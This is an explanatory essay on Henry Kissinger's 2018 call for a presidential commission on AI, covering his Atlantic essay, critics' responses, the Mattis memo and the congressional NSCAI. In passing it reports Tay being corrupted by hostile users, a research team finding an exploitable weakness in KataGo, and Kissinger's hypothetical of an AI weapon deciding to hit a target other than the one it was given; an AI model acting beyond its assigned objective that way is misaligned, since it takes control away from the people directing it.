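# Kissinger's 2018 Call for a Presidential Commission on Artificial Intelligence

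## The essay's argument and its proposal

In 2018 Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, asked the US government to consider a presidential commission on artificial intelligence (AI). The request is one sentence in the last paragraph of his essay *How the Enlightenment Ends*, which The Atlantic published online in mid-May and in its June print issue. Kissinger spends almost all of the essay before that sentence arguing that society had no philosophy ready for machines that learn, and that the people building them had little incentive to supply one. Congress created an AI commission that August, but its sponsors had introduced their bills before the essay appeared, so it is not obvious what the proposal changed.

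### Kissinger and his earlier commissions

Kissinger (1923–2023) taught at Harvard before he served Presidents Nixon and Ford as national security adviser and secretary of state. He was about to turn 95 when the essay came out, and his interest in AI puzzled many readers, but not his biographer Niall Ferguson. In the foreword to Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt's *Genesis* (2024), Ferguson points out that Kissinger first became famous for a book about another new technology, *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy* (1957). In January 1968 Kissinger also wrote a paper for Nelson Rockefeller on how computers might help officials who had more information than they could handle in a crisis. After his first year in the Nixon White House he tried to get such a computer, but the CIA turned him down.

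A presidential commission is a temporary advisory body that a president sets up, usually by executive order, to study a question and report. Its members can recommend laws, budgets or new agencies, but they cannot make rules, and they cannot compel witnesses unless Congress gives them that power. Congress can also create a commission by statute, which sets the mandate, who appoints the members and when they report.

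Kissinger had chaired a presidential commission himself. In July 1983 President Reagan put him in charge of the National Bipartisan Commission on Central America, while Congress was resisting the administration's policy in the region. In January 1984 the commission recommended about $8 billion in economic aid over five years and more military aid for El Salvador. Congress then had to decide whether to provide the money.

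His next appointment lasted a little over two weeks. On November 27, 2002, President Bush signed the act that established the commission on the September 11 attacks, and he chose Kissinger to head it, according to *Birth of the 9/11 Commission*, a History.com article. Kissinger's consulting firm had private clients, and the Congressional Research Service concluded that every commission member had to name clients who had paid more than $5,000 over the previous two years (Los Angeles Times, 2002). Kissinger wrote to Bush on December 13 that he had been ready to show the White House all relevant financial information (Federation of American Scientists, 2002). But he stepped down, and CBS News quoted his explanation that satisfying every concern would have "significantly delayed" the work. The episode has some bearing on his 2018 proposal, because eminent people tend to have clients, board seats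 and investments, and a commission on AI would presumably recruit some of them from a very rich industry.

### The conference session: 2015 or 2016?

Kissinger opened the essay by recalling a conference on transatlantic issues three years earlier. He was about to skip a session on AI, but the speaker's opening remarks persuaded him to stay. The speaker described a program that would soon challenge champions at Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones and try to surround more territory than the opponent. Kissinger was amazed, then uneasy, and afterwards organised informal dialogues with acquaintances in technology and the humanities.

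Later accounts identify the conference as Bilderberg, a private annual meeting of 120 to 150 politicians, executives and academics from Europe and North America, and date it to 2016. The earliest, *Henry Kissinger speaks at College of Computing celebration* (2019), from MIT's student newspaper The Tech, reports Kissinger saying that he became interested in AI after a 2016 conference where Eric Schmidt, the former executive chairman of Google, encouraged him to attend the talk. TIME's 2021 interview, *Henry Kissinger's Last Crusade*, gives the same year and names Bilderberg. *Henry Kissinger says he wants to call attention to the dangers* (Bove, 2023) repeats the date but relies on TIME, so it is not independent evidence. Kissinger gave his most vivid account, without a year, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology* in December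 2021. He said he was trying to avoid the lecture when Schmidt, whom he did not know well, stood in the doorway and urged him to go back in.

The essay itself points to the group's June 2015 meeting in the Austrian Tyrol, held three years before publication. DW's *Ripe for conspiracy theorists?* (2015) reported that the organisers' topics for that meeting included artificial intelligence. The press release from Bilderberg Meetings (2016) for the Dresden meeting a year later listed "technological innovation" but had no item on AI.

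The history of Go is even harder to reconcile with the 2016 date. The program was AlphaGo, built by DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought in 2014 for £400 million, according to The Times Magazine. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016, so by June 2016 nobody would have introduced it as a program about to challenge champions.

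Kissinger, Schmidt and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis appear on both the 2015 list in Deutsche Wirtschafts Nachrichten's *Liste der Bilderberg-Teilnehmer veröffentlicht* (2015) and the 2016 list in City A.M.'s *Bilderberg meets today*, so attendance does not show which year Kissinger heard the talk. The Guardian guessed in 2015 that Google's executives would lead the AI session, in a passage that Truthdig's *What We Know (and Don't Know) About This Year's Bilderberg Meeting* reprinted, but the meeting's rules forbid participants to reveal who spoke. The year 2016 could still fit if the speaker meant AlphaGo's May 2017 match against Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player. But 2015 fits every detail in the essay, and the case for 2016 seems to rest on Kissinger's later memory. The 2015 list also includes James Mattis, who as defense secretary would ask President Trump for an AI commission in the month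 the essay appeared.

### From the printing press to machines that learn

Kissinger based his argument on a history of how people come to know things. He wrote that the printing press let empirical inquiry displace religious doctrine, and that the Age of Reason that followed produced the thought behind the present world order. He argued that a new technological revolution was upsetting that order and might end in a world of machines "ungoverned by ethical or philosophical norms".

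In Kissinger's account, the internet had already started the damage. People online retrieve and manipulate information but seldom put it in context. Search engines learn each user's preferences and personalise the results, so that "truth becomes relative". Social media exposes people to the opinions of multitudes and deprives them of the solitude in which they form convictions. Political messages aimed at small groups break up consensus and leave leaders no time to reflect. Kissinger offered no evidence for these claims, and the passage is closer to lament than to argument. It is at least consistent with his 1968 paper, which already described officials overwhelmed by data.

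Kissinger then distinguished automation from AI, and the rest of the essay depends on this distinction. In automation, which "deals with means", people set an objective and the machine reaches it. AI, he wrote, "deals with ends; it establishes its own objectives", and it is "inherently unstable" because it keeps revising itself in the light of new data. Taken literally, the claim about objectives is wrong, and Kissinger contradicted it himself. Later in the essay he wrote that AI "knows only one purpose: to win" and is likely to win "any game assigned to it", which means that whoever assigns the game sets the objective.

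The programs Kissinger used as examples show where the confusion lies. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) described how they built AlphaGo. They first trained a neural network to predict human moves, using about 30 million positions from games between strong players. The program then improved by playing against versions of itself and adjusting the network towards moves that led to wins. A second network learned from those games to estimate who would win from any position. During a match, the program searched ahead from the current position, using the two networks to choose which moves to examine and to evaluate the positions they led to.

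DeepMind stopped training on human games only in 2017. AlphaGo Zero received the rules of Go, began with random moves and learned entirely by playing against itself. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. AlphaZero applied the same method to chess, the Japanese game shogi and Go. Within four hours of training, it played chess better than Stockfish, then the leading chess program.

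Kissinger was therefore right that DeepMind gave AlphaZero only the basic rules. But his account of the conference is inaccurate, because no program that trained itself from the rules alone existed in 2015 or 2016. He seems to have attributed AlphaGo Zero's training method to its predecessor.

In all three cases the programmers set the objective, a score for winning and a penalty for losing, and the programs worked out which positions and moves served it. A defensible version of Kissinger's distinction would be that AI takes its ends from people but finds its own means, including intermediate aims that nobody wrote down. This is weaker than what he claimed, but it is enough to support most of his worries. He came close to it in the TIME interview, when he said that a weapon told to hit target A might decide that something else met the criteria even better.

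Two of the essay's other technical claims are inaccurate. AI systems are not necessarily "in constant flux". DeepMind froze AlphaGo before the match with Lee, so the program learned nothing between games. "Unprecedented memorization and computation" is also a poor description of what made these programs strong. AlphaZero examined some 60,000 chess positions a second, compared with about 60 million for Stockfish, and won because its network was much better at picking the positions worth examining.

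### The three concerns

Kissinger's first worry was that AI would produce unintended results. He thought a machine was less likely to turn on its makers than to misread its instructions for lack of context. His example was Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and designed to chat like a 19-year-old girl. Within a day it was posting racist and sexist messages. Kissinger attributed this to its inability to define "friendly" and "reasonable", and asked what could have taught it the meaning of "offensive", a word on which people themselves disagree. His explanation leaves out the users who set out to corrupt Tay, partly by getting it to repeat what they typed. Tay is better evidence that Microsoft failed to plan for hostile users than that a machine misunderstood an order, but Kissinger's general point does not depend on this example. He warned that small deviations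 could build up into "catastrophic departures", and that requiring AI to be ethical would not help much, since whole academic disciplines exist because people disagree about what that means.

He also feared that AI would change human thought even when it did what people wanted. AlphaGo, he wrote, had won with moves that humans had not conceived and had "not yet successfully learned to overcome". He asked whether such moves were beyond the human brain or whether people could learn them from "a new master".

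Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, studied 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman Go program to estimate how each move affected the player's chance of winning, compared with the move the program would have chosen. Encouragingly, professionals made markedly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. They also tried unprecedented moves more often, and those moves were better than earlier novel moves had been. The timing alone doesn't prove that the programs caused the improvement, but professionals openly train with them, and it is hard to think of another explanation that fits the date.

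People have even found ways to win. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Admittedly, it was the program that found the weakness, but Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned to exploit it and beat KataGo without further help from a computer.

But Kissinger's complaint was only partly about skill. He wrote that before AI, Go players sought both to win and to learn strategies that might apply elsewhere in life, and that a machine that only wins had changed the game's purpose. Statistics about moves cannot refute that claim. Lee Sedol retired in 2019 and told the Yonhap news agency that even the best human player now faced "an entity that cannot be defeated", which suggests that at least one great player cared about something besides skill.

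The remaining concern, and the most important for the essay's thesis, was that AI would reach correct conclusions but be unable to explain them. Kissinger argued that each age had its own way of explaining the world: religion in the Middle Ages, then reason, then history in the 19th century and ideology in the 20th. If machines surpassed human powers of explanation, societies might no longer be able to interpret their own world "in terms that are meaningful to them". This concern has a sound technical basis. AlphaGo's networks produce a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win, but not reasons that a player could state.

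The reasons behind an AI's answers may not be out of reach. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted chess concepts from inside AlphaZero and showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated them. All four then did better on new positions of the same kind. But the study was small and covered only one game, and as of late 2026 no method can reliably recover the reasons behind the answers of far larger, general-purpose models.

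Kissinger sometimes saw mystery where there was none. At MIT he wondered where self-driving cars had learned to inch forward at a stoplight, since "that's not in their instructions". The Tech added that engineers either program cars to do it or train them on data from drivers who do. The essay raised a harder case, arguing that a driverless car forced to choose between killing a grandparent and killing a child could not explain its choice. Yet it said such cars were likely to be "prevalent on roads within a decade". With less than two years of that decade left, the forecast looks premature but not unreasonable. In late 2026 driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities, but most roads have none.

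### What Kissinger proposed

Kissinger then argued that no group had both the competence and the motive to examine these concerns. Scientists wanted to explore what was technically possible, and companies saw "commercial vistas of fabulous scale". Philosophers and other humanists, who had helped to shape earlier ideas of world order, knew too little about the technology or were in awe of it. Governments were more likely to study AI's uses in security and intelligence than its effects on "the human condition". He proposed a commission to fill this gap.

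This is also why he wanted the country to study AI "above all, from the point of view of relating AI to humanistic traditions". The Enlightenment, he wrote, began with philosophical insights that a new technology then spread, whereas the present had "a potentially dominating technology in search of a guiding philosophy". The essay's own history undermines this contrast. Printing came about two centuries before the Enlightenment, and Kissinger had earlier credited the press with making the Age of Reason possible. By that account, printing also came before its guiding philosophy. The remaining difference is speed, since Europe had generations to catch up and Kissinger doubted that anyone would have them this time.

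His other premise was that the United States had not yet "systematically explored" AI as a nation, while other countries had made it a major project. This needs qualifying because the Obama White House had published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* in October 2016, with recommendations on regulation, fairness, jobs and weapons, which Kissinger did not mention. But it was a policy report by officials and contained little of the philosophy he was asking for.

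In a brief proposal, Kissinger wrote that the US government "should consider" creating "a presidential commission of eminent thinkers" whose task would be "to help develop a national vision". He asked the government only to consider the idea, and only a president can create such a commission. He did not specify whether the thinkers should be philosophers, engineers, former officials or a mixture. The vision they would help develop is much less definite than a law, a budget or a strategy. In the preceding sentence, Kissinger also asked AI developers to put his questions to themselves and build the answers into their engineering.

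He may have had a precedent in mind. In the TIME interview he recalled professors from Harvard, MIT and Caltech who met on Saturday afternoons, when nuclear weapons were new, and "came up with the arms-control idea". Those were private seminars, and a public commission needs more formal arrangements. Kissinger did not say how many members it should have, who besides the president might choose them, or what they would have to disclose about their business interests, the issue over which his own chairmanship had failed in 2002. He named no budget or staff. He also did not say whether members could demand documents from companies or inspect their systems, powers that would matter a great deal because a few private firms were building the technology largely out of public view. He set no date for a report, but warned that if the effort did not begin soon, the country would find that it had begun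 too late.

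## How critics and the Pentagon responded

Reviewers of the essay argued about Kissinger's past, his grasp of the technology and his idea of the Enlightenment, but said little about his proposed commission. Within weeks, Defense Secretary James Mattis asked President Trump to create one. He quoted a phrase of Kissinger's in support, but used it to mean something different.

### Reviews of the essay

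On May 18, 2018, a reviewer at the blog Boing Boing called Kissinger a war criminal, citing the coup in Chile, the killings in Bangladesh and the secret bombing of Indochina, and dismissed the essay as "anodyne, poorly argued" and years out of date. Kissinger's record is relevant to his proposal because he wanted the government to take advice from a small group of eminent people, though it cannot show that his argument about AI is wrong. The reviewer accused him of having long believed that the state should gather its cleverest people in secret rooms to decide who would live and who would die. An advisory commission that reports in public would be very different, but Kissinger had not said who would choose its members or what they would have to disclose, so he had no ready answer to the suspicion.

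The reviewer also objected that the complaints about search engines and lost wisdom were about "the entire 21st century" and not about AI. This objection is fair to the essay's passage on the internet. The closest Kissinger comes to a defence is his claim that the internet "prefigures" problems that AI will make more acute, and his three main concerns are all about machines that learn. The reviewer accepted one of these concerns, writing that pretty much everyone agreed that the reasoning of machine-learning models was hard or impossible to follow.

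The charge that Kissinger expected robots to become "our overlords" is wrong, since he thought AI was more likely to cause harm by misreading instructions than by rebelling. Boing Boing had a stronger point about companies. The reviewer argued that technology firms used anti-hacking and copyright law to stop outsiders from examining their algorithms, and had grown too large for competitors or lawmakers to discipline. Kissinger noticed the commercial motive but offered no remedy except to ask developers to reflect. A commission without power to demand documents would have faced the same obstacle. The reviewer reprinted the essay's last two paragraphs, including the request for a commission, but did not comment on that request.

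*Why Henry Kissinger--or Anyone Else--Shouldn't Fear AI*, a post on Scientific American's former blog network, makes a more technical objection. It accuses Kissinger of the "conflation error" of treating success at games as a sign of similar success elsewhere. A program can learn so much by practising chess and Go because their rules never change. The post compares insurance claims and supply chains to a version of chess in which the rules vary by place and day, and players can sometimes decide what a piece does after the game has begun. Nobody can write down all the rules for such work, so developers have to feed the system huge amounts of data, and they may need a year or more to find out whether it works.

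This is a good objection to the way Kissinger used AlphaZero. He went straight from its mastery of chess to asking where AI would be in five years. But ChatGPT came out four and a half years later, and general-purpose models now write software and answer open-ended questions, so his extrapolation held up better than the reasoning behind it. Developers built these models by training them on enormous quantities of human writing, which is closer to the data-heavy approach in the blog post than to a program that starts with only the rules.

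The author also gave some evidence for Kissinger's side. After a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, investigators could get operating data from the car but no explanation of why it had hit the pedestrian. Kissinger had made the same point with his hypothetical driverless car. The author worried most that, because policymakers listened to a former secretary of state, Kissinger's mistakes could do more damage than those of Elon Musk or Stephen Hawking.

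Other critics thought that Kissinger underrated people. *Henry Kissinger's misplaced warnings about artificial intelligence*, an October 2018 post on the blog World of Weird Things, cites doctors who did not take the output of an IBM cancer-treatment system at face value. That is a reasonable reply to his warning against "merely accepting the results". But those doctors had learned medicine without the machine and could recognise a bad recommendation. Kissinger also worried that AI would "over time diminish human competence", and one would look for that effect in people who train with the machine from the start.

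In *What Begins After the End of the Enlightenment?* (2019), the philosopher Yuk Hui replied to Kissinger by asking why more capable machines should end the Enlightenment at all. Kissinger's text contains a brief answer. He defined the Enlightenment as an attempt to submit traditional beliefs to "a liberated, analytic human reason". On that definition, it would end once people had to accept conclusions that their own reason could not check.

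Hui rejected that picture because he regarded technology as the Enlightenment's continuation. He saw the Enlightenment as a political movement as well as an intellectual one. In his account, European powers used ships and weapons to colonise the world, and their technology then made European modernity the standard by which every other society measured its progress. The West lost its lead once Japan and later China had mastered the same technology, and Hui suspected that this loss partly explained the talk of the Enlightenment ending. He pointed out that Kissinger had written his Harvard honours thesis partly on Oswald Spengler, the German theorist of Western decline. The connection is suggestive, but Kissinger's 2018 essay contains almost nothing about the decline of the West. In it, he feared for "human consciousness" and for societies in general.

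Hui also asked why, if AI threatens everyone's understanding of the world, the essay closes by calling for a national priority for the United States. Hui slightly overstated Kissinger's request, which was to give priority to studying AI and its relation to humanistic traditions, not to AI research as such. Still, the only reason Kissinger gave for making this a national task was that other countries had made AI "a major national project". That argument from competition fits awkwardly with the rest of the essay. Hui also complained that Kissinger wanted technologists to learn from the history of philosophy without specifying "which history and which philosophy", a question a commission would have had to settle at the outset.

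Hui's answer was "technodiversity", the idea that different cultures could develop technology within their own understandings of nature and of the human place in it. He used an analogy from physics, where velocity has a direction as well as a magnitude, so a body can accelerate by turning. He treated Kissinger's essay more as "an invitation to think beyond the end of the Enlightenment" than as something to attack, and he finished with Kissinger's warning about starting too late.

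Friendlier responses were short or came years later. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, linked to Kissinger's essay from its news page on June 1, 2018, but offered no opinion. Axios' *Will AI make us dumb?* (2018) called the essay "much-read" and took up its worry about critical thinking. After ChatGPT's release, Fortune (2023) credited Kissinger with being preoccupied with AI years before chatbots became popular. RealClearWorld's *Kissinger Foresaw the Power and Potential of AI*, published a year after his death, recalls that many people were surprised in 2018 that he had a view on the subject. An opinion piece in TIME said he "understood the stakes", citing a late remark that AI could be as consequential as nuclear weapons and less predictable. Kissinger deserves credit for seeing early that AI would matter a great deal, but his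 admirers said no more than his critics about whether a commission was the right response.

### The Mattis memo

Mattis sent his memo to Trump in May 2018, and it became public on August 26, when Cade Metz reported on it in The New York Times. The newspaper had obtained a copy, according to *James Mattis Asks White House to Develop National AI Strategy* (Edwards, 2018). Congress had already created its own commission when the story ran. Sean McWillie, in an undated guest column for the military news site SOFREP, described the memo as "still unreleased". No full text appears to have come out since, so what is known about the memo comes from the few phrases that journalists quoted.

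Mattis probably sent the memo in the second half of May, when the essay was at most a couple of weeks old. He quoted the essay, which went online in mid-May, and VentureBeat reported that he wrote the memo some weeks after the White House formed an AI committee on May 10.

Mattis told Trump that the United States was not keeping pace with China. He asked for a national AI strategy comparable to China's and recommended a presidential commission. China's plan, announced in 2017, aimed to make the country the world leader in AI by 2030, partly through what China calls "military-civil fusion" with companies such as Baidu and Tencent. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, repeated the Times's account that the commission was meant to inspire "a whole of country effort" that would put the United States in the lead, both in defense and in the broader "transformation of the human condition".

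Mattis borrowed the phrase "transformation of the human condition" from Kissinger's essay, where Kissinger complained that governments were more likely to investigate AI's uses in security and intelligence than to explore that transformation. Mattis kept the contrast between defense and something larger, and the head of the Pentagon deserves credit for asking for more than defense. But he wanted the country to lead the transformation, whereas Kissinger had wanted the government to explore it.

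A government can explore a change without wanting it, and Kissinger feared this one. His "most ominous concern" was that AI could diminish "the human condition itself as it turns it into data". Leading a transformation means treating it as desirable, or at least as something a rival will otherwise lead, and the comparison with China suggests that Mattis was thinking mainly of the rival. The full memo might support a gentler reading, in which America would lead in understanding the change, but little else that Mattis said in office supports this. The Center for Public Integrity's *Pentagon spells out its rationale for embracing artificial intelligence* reports that he repeatedly named a "more lethal" military as his main goal, including through the use of AI.

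Kissinger's remark about other countries' national projects gave the defense secretary a reason to read the essay as a call to compete. A VentureBeat article moved further from the essay's philosophy, interpreting the "whole country effort" as more partnerships with private companies. Such partnerships were contentious in August 2018. Thousands of Google employees had protested against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon AI program, and Google had given up the contract. Trump was also accusing Google of rigging its search results against him the week the memo became public.

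### The White House committee

The White House had already chosen a different kind of body. On May 10, 2018, days before the essay appeared, it announced a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence at a meeting it held on AI in industry with more than 100 officials, academics and executives. According to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Summary of the 2018 White House Summit on AI for American Industry* (2018), the committee was to advise on research priorities that cut across agencies, consider partnerships with industry and universities, improve the planning of federal AI research, and find government data and computing power that researchers could use.

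The members were the government's most senior research officials, including the heads of the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, along with representatives of the National Security Council and the budget office. The committee had no seats for people outside government, such as philosophers. According to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Update from the National Science and Technology Council Select Committee* (2018), it did not hold its second meeting until November 30, more than six months after the announcement.

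Michael Kratsios, Trump's deputy assistant for technology policy, explained the reasoning behind this at the May meeting. He said the administration was "not in the business of conquering imaginary beasts" and that the best thing government could do was often to "get out of the way". Nobody, he said, had imposed red tape before Edison's light bulb or regulated flight before the Wright brothers flew. Kratsios conceded that most of AI's benefits and challenges were still unknown, but did not think this justified intervening in advance. Kissinger also saw how much was unknown, but concluded that the country should study AI urgently. The two positions could be reconciled, since a commission could study AI and report on it without regulating anyone, but an administration that regarded the dangers as imaginary had little reason to appoint eminent thinkers to examine them.

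Trump is not known to have replied to Mattis. In February 2019, after Mattis had left office, Trump signed an executive order on AI that at least partly met the request for a national strategy. The order created no presidential commission and, as Axios' *The Pentagon's alluring AI pitch to Silicon Valley* (2019) noted, did not name China.

### An echo in the Pentagon's strategy

A day after the order, the Department of Defense published a summary of its 2018 AI strategy. One sentence of the preface closely resembles the passage in which Kissinger listed what the United States had not yet done as a nation.

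| Kissinger's essay | Department of Defense strategy summary |
|---|---|
| "systematically explored its full scope" | "systematically explore AI's full potential" |
| "studied its implications" | "study its implications" |
| "begun the process of ultimate learning" | "begin the process of learning about its impact on defense" |

The three steps come in the same order and in nearly the same words. Any one match could be a coincidence, but the whole sequence probably is not, because "begin the process of learning" is an unusual phrase. The department's secretary had also quoted the essay a few months earlier. Still, no borrowing is documented. The summary quotes the 2018 National Defense Strategy but does not mention Kissinger. Brookings says Brendan McCord, the founder of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, helped write the AI strategy, but that does not establish who drafted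 the preface or what they had read.

If the drafters did draw on Kissinger's essay, they altered it much as Mattis had. They would have changed "full scope", which can include harm, to "full potential", and narrowed "ultimate learning", whose meaning is unclear, to learning about defense. Kissinger had also wanted the study to supply a philosophy for a technology that lacked one, whereas the department intended to learn while it accelerated the adoption of AI. Both saw a threat to the international order, but Kissinger attributed it to the technology and the department to Chinese and Russian investment in it.

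The department did address two of his three concerns, treating them as engineering problems. It promised to fund research on systems with fewer accidents and "less unexpected behavior", and on "explainable AI", so that users could understand the basis of a system's output. It also promised to develop ethical principles for military AI after consulting experts from universities, companies and other countries. Kissinger's remaining concern was that AI would cause people to lose their capacity for reasoning and judgment. The department was confident that machines would instead take over tedious work and free people for "higher-level reasoning and judgment".

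## The commission Congress created and how it differed

When Mattis asked Trump for a presidential commission on AI, Congress was already working on its own. The two would have shared little beyond their subject, and the congressional commission became even less like Kissinger's idea as the proposal moved through the legislature.

### Bills older than the essay

Representative Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican who chaired a House subcommittee on emerging threats, introduced the *National Security Commission Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018* on March 20, 2018, almost two months before Kissinger's essay. Senators Joni Ernst and Catherine Cortez Masto introduced the Senate's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018* on May 9, several days before the essay. Later that month, the House took up the yearly defense policy bill, the National Defense Authorization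 Act (NDAA). Trump signed the final act, which included the commission, on August 13 at Fort Drum, an army base in Stefanik's district. AIP, a physics organisation that follows science policy, called her the key lawmaker behind the provision.

So Kissinger did not give Congress the idea for a commission. Stefanik's stated reasons for her bill were leadership and security. In FedScoop's *Stefanik bill calls for commission to study AI's national security benefits*, she said it was critical that the United States become "the global leader" in AI. Federal Times' *New bill would prepare US for artificial intelligence threat* (2018) linked the bill to officials' growing worry about China. It also quoted Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, who had said a few days earlier that a national response needed "a national push from above". Calls for a national effort on AI were already common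 in defense circles when Kissinger made his.

There is little sign that the essay won the bill any support between mid-May and August, though it could still have done so. No member of Congress seems to have cited it in favour of the commission, but this is weak evidence because members and their staff do much of their persuading in private. When Stefanik recounted the commission's history at a hearing in September 2020, she began with her own bill and did not mention Kissinger. The Mattis memo could not have swayed public debate on the bill because it became public only after Trump had signed the act.

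The text of the law suggests that Kissinger's essay did not influence the drafting. Stefanik's bill already listed ethics in March, so Congress did not need Kissinger to raise it. Both the House and Senate bills asked the commission to consider the ethics of AI in "future applications" generally, but the final law added the words "related to national security and defense". Congress also dropped an item on protecting privacy, which both bills had contained, and the Senate's item on workers who lose their jobs to AI. If the essay had influenced the drafting, the humanistic part of the mandate would likely have grown over the summer. Instead it shrank, probably because the commission was now part of a defense act.

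### What section 1051 required

Section 1051 of the act established the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). Congress told it to consider the "methods and means necessary to advance the development" of AI for the country's security and defense. Congress therefore took for granted that the country should welcome AI, whereas Kissinger had wanted the country to think first about whether to welcome it and in what form.

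| | Kissinger's proposal | Section 1051 |
|---|---|---|
| Created by | The president | Congress |
| Members | "Eminent thinkers", number unspecified | 15, of whom members of Congress chose 12 |
| Task | Help to develop "a national vision" | Review advances in AI and recommend action by Congress and the executive branch |
| Main viewpoint | Humanistic traditions | National security and defense |
| Place of ethics | Central | One of nine named subjects |
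| Budget | None named | $10 million from the Defense Department's funds |
| End date | None named | October 2020, later extended by a year |

The other eight subjects included American competitiveness, ways to keep a technological advantage, foreign investment, research funding, recruitment, shared training data and the risks of military AI under the laws of war. Under one item, which came fairly close to Kissinger's concerns, the commission was to consider how AI might evolve and what mechanisms could manage it, though again only in relation to security and defense.

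Stefanik wanted 11 members, chosen by the defense secretary and the leaders of the two armed services committees. Congress preferred the Senate's plan, in which the chair and senior opposition member of each of six committees picked one person each, the defense secretary picked two more, and the commerce secretary picked one. The resulting commission was bipartisan and had allies on every committee that would later vote on its advice, a practical advantage that Kissinger's commission would have lacked.

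Congress placed the NSCAI "in the executive branch". Trump (2018) welcomed the commission but rejected that description in his *Statement on Signing the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*. He argued that the separation of powers kept the NSCAI out of the executive branch because members of Congress appointed 12 of its 15 commissioners. He said his administration would treat it as an independent entity, so by his account it was not a presidential commission.

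### Who served

The commissioners elected Eric Schmidt as chair and Work as vice chair. NSCAI's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, a set of internal papers from late 2018, contains draft biographies of many of the other commissioners. Four worked for large technology companies: Safra Catz was co-chief executive of Oracle, Andy Jassy ran Amazon's cloud business, Andrew Moore directed AI at Google's cloud business, and Eric Horvitz was a director of Microsoft's research arm. Steve Chien led an AI group at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Kenneth Ford and William Mark ran computing research at non-profit institutes, and José-Marie Griffiths, an information scientist, was president of Dakota State University.

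Gilman Louie, a venture capitalist, had founded In-Q-Tel, which finds new technology for the CIA. Katharina McFarland had managed weapons purchases for the Army, and Mignon Clyburn had spent nine years on the Federal Communications Commission. Inside Defense reported that Chris Darby took a seat after Senator Mark Warner withdrew his first choice, a fellow senator.

None of the commissioners was a philosopher or historian by profession. Jason Matheny came closest. Before he directed the intelligence agencies' advanced research programme, he had studied existential risks (dangers that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects) at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Horvitz had done some of what Kissinger asked of AI developers by establishing a hundred-year study of AI's effects on society and helping to found the Partnership on AI, an industry body concerned with AI's social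 consequences. NSCAI also consulted ethicists on its security strategy, but it did not ask them to write a national vision.

### Kissinger speaks to the commission

In November 2019 the NSCAI invited Kissinger to speak at its "Strength Through Innovation" conference in Washington. Nadia Schadlow, formerly Trump's deputy national security adviser for strategy, questioned him on stage. According to Gizmodo's *Henry Kissinger Warns That AI Will Fundamentally Alter Human Consciousness*, he told the audience that he did not look at AI as a technical person and had become convinced that it would bring a change in human consciousness "like the Enlightenment". He had feared in his essay that AI would end the Enlightenment, but here he compared the two in scale. He added that he was not arguing against AI, which might even "save us".

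He repeated his complaint that developers paid too little attention to what would happen if "mankind is surrounded by automatic actions" that nobody could explain. He had recently told college students, "You work on the applications, I work on the implications." He also thought that many decision-makers, who made up much of his audience that day, still saw AI as a new technical departure and had not grasped that it would change how people perceived the world.

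The strategic part of the talk was newer. Kissinger said that a government cannot put an AI capability "on the table" as it can a missile, and that a country under attack might not know for some time where the threat had come from. That uncertainty matters because deterrence depends on a credible threat to retaliate, which requires knowing who attacked. A government could also retaliate against the wrong country.

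Kissinger said that the concept of arms control would need rethinking too. He did not explain how, but the difficulty is that inspectors and satellites cannot count algorithms as they could count the missiles and launchers limited by Cold War nuclear treaties. He still expected armed forces to use algorithms in their decisions, and he wanted planners to test them in war games first. As a warning, he cited the start of the First World War, when a series of logical steps led to consequences that no one had wanted. He also asked how commanders could change the behaviour of a weapon designed for one task once circumstances had changed.

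These questions suited a commission on national security much better than the essay's worries about solitude or the purpose of Go. By late 2019 Kissinger had moved some way towards the NSCAI's agenda, but it is harder to show whether the NSCAI also moved towards his.

Schmidt described that agenda to a House subcommittee in September 2020. "We want America to win," he said, according to the transcript in the House Armed Services Committee's *Interim Review of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Effort* (2021). He thought China had gone from being a near peer to a peer, perhaps a year or two behind. He said the commission discussed ethics partly because "we want to win in a way that is compatible with American values". Schmidt treated those values as already known and wanted to keep to them while competing, whereas Kissinger doubted that existing values and philosophy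 were adequate to the technology.

Schmidt called AI a new system of knowledge and reasoning, which is close to Kissinger's view. But Schmidt's warning that AI could "homogenize thought" was about authoritarian governments using it deliberately, while Kissinger thought AI could impoverish thought in a free society without anyone intending it.

### The final report

The NSCAI published its final report in March 2021. It has 16 chapters and separate "blueprints" that include draft laws and executive orders. In *Joint Written Testimony*, Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) summarised the report for two House committees that month. They argued that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade and that the US government was "neither organizing nor investing to win".

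The commissioners wanted Congress to double non-defense spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. Defense One (2021) reported that they also wanted the Defense Department to spend at least $8 billion a year on such research. They called for the department to be ready for AI-enabled warfare by 2025. Under their proposals, a new council under the vice president would direct technology strategy, and a digital service academy would train technical staff for the government. The United States would also triple the number of its national AI research institutes, tighten export controls on chipmaking equipment and stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips.

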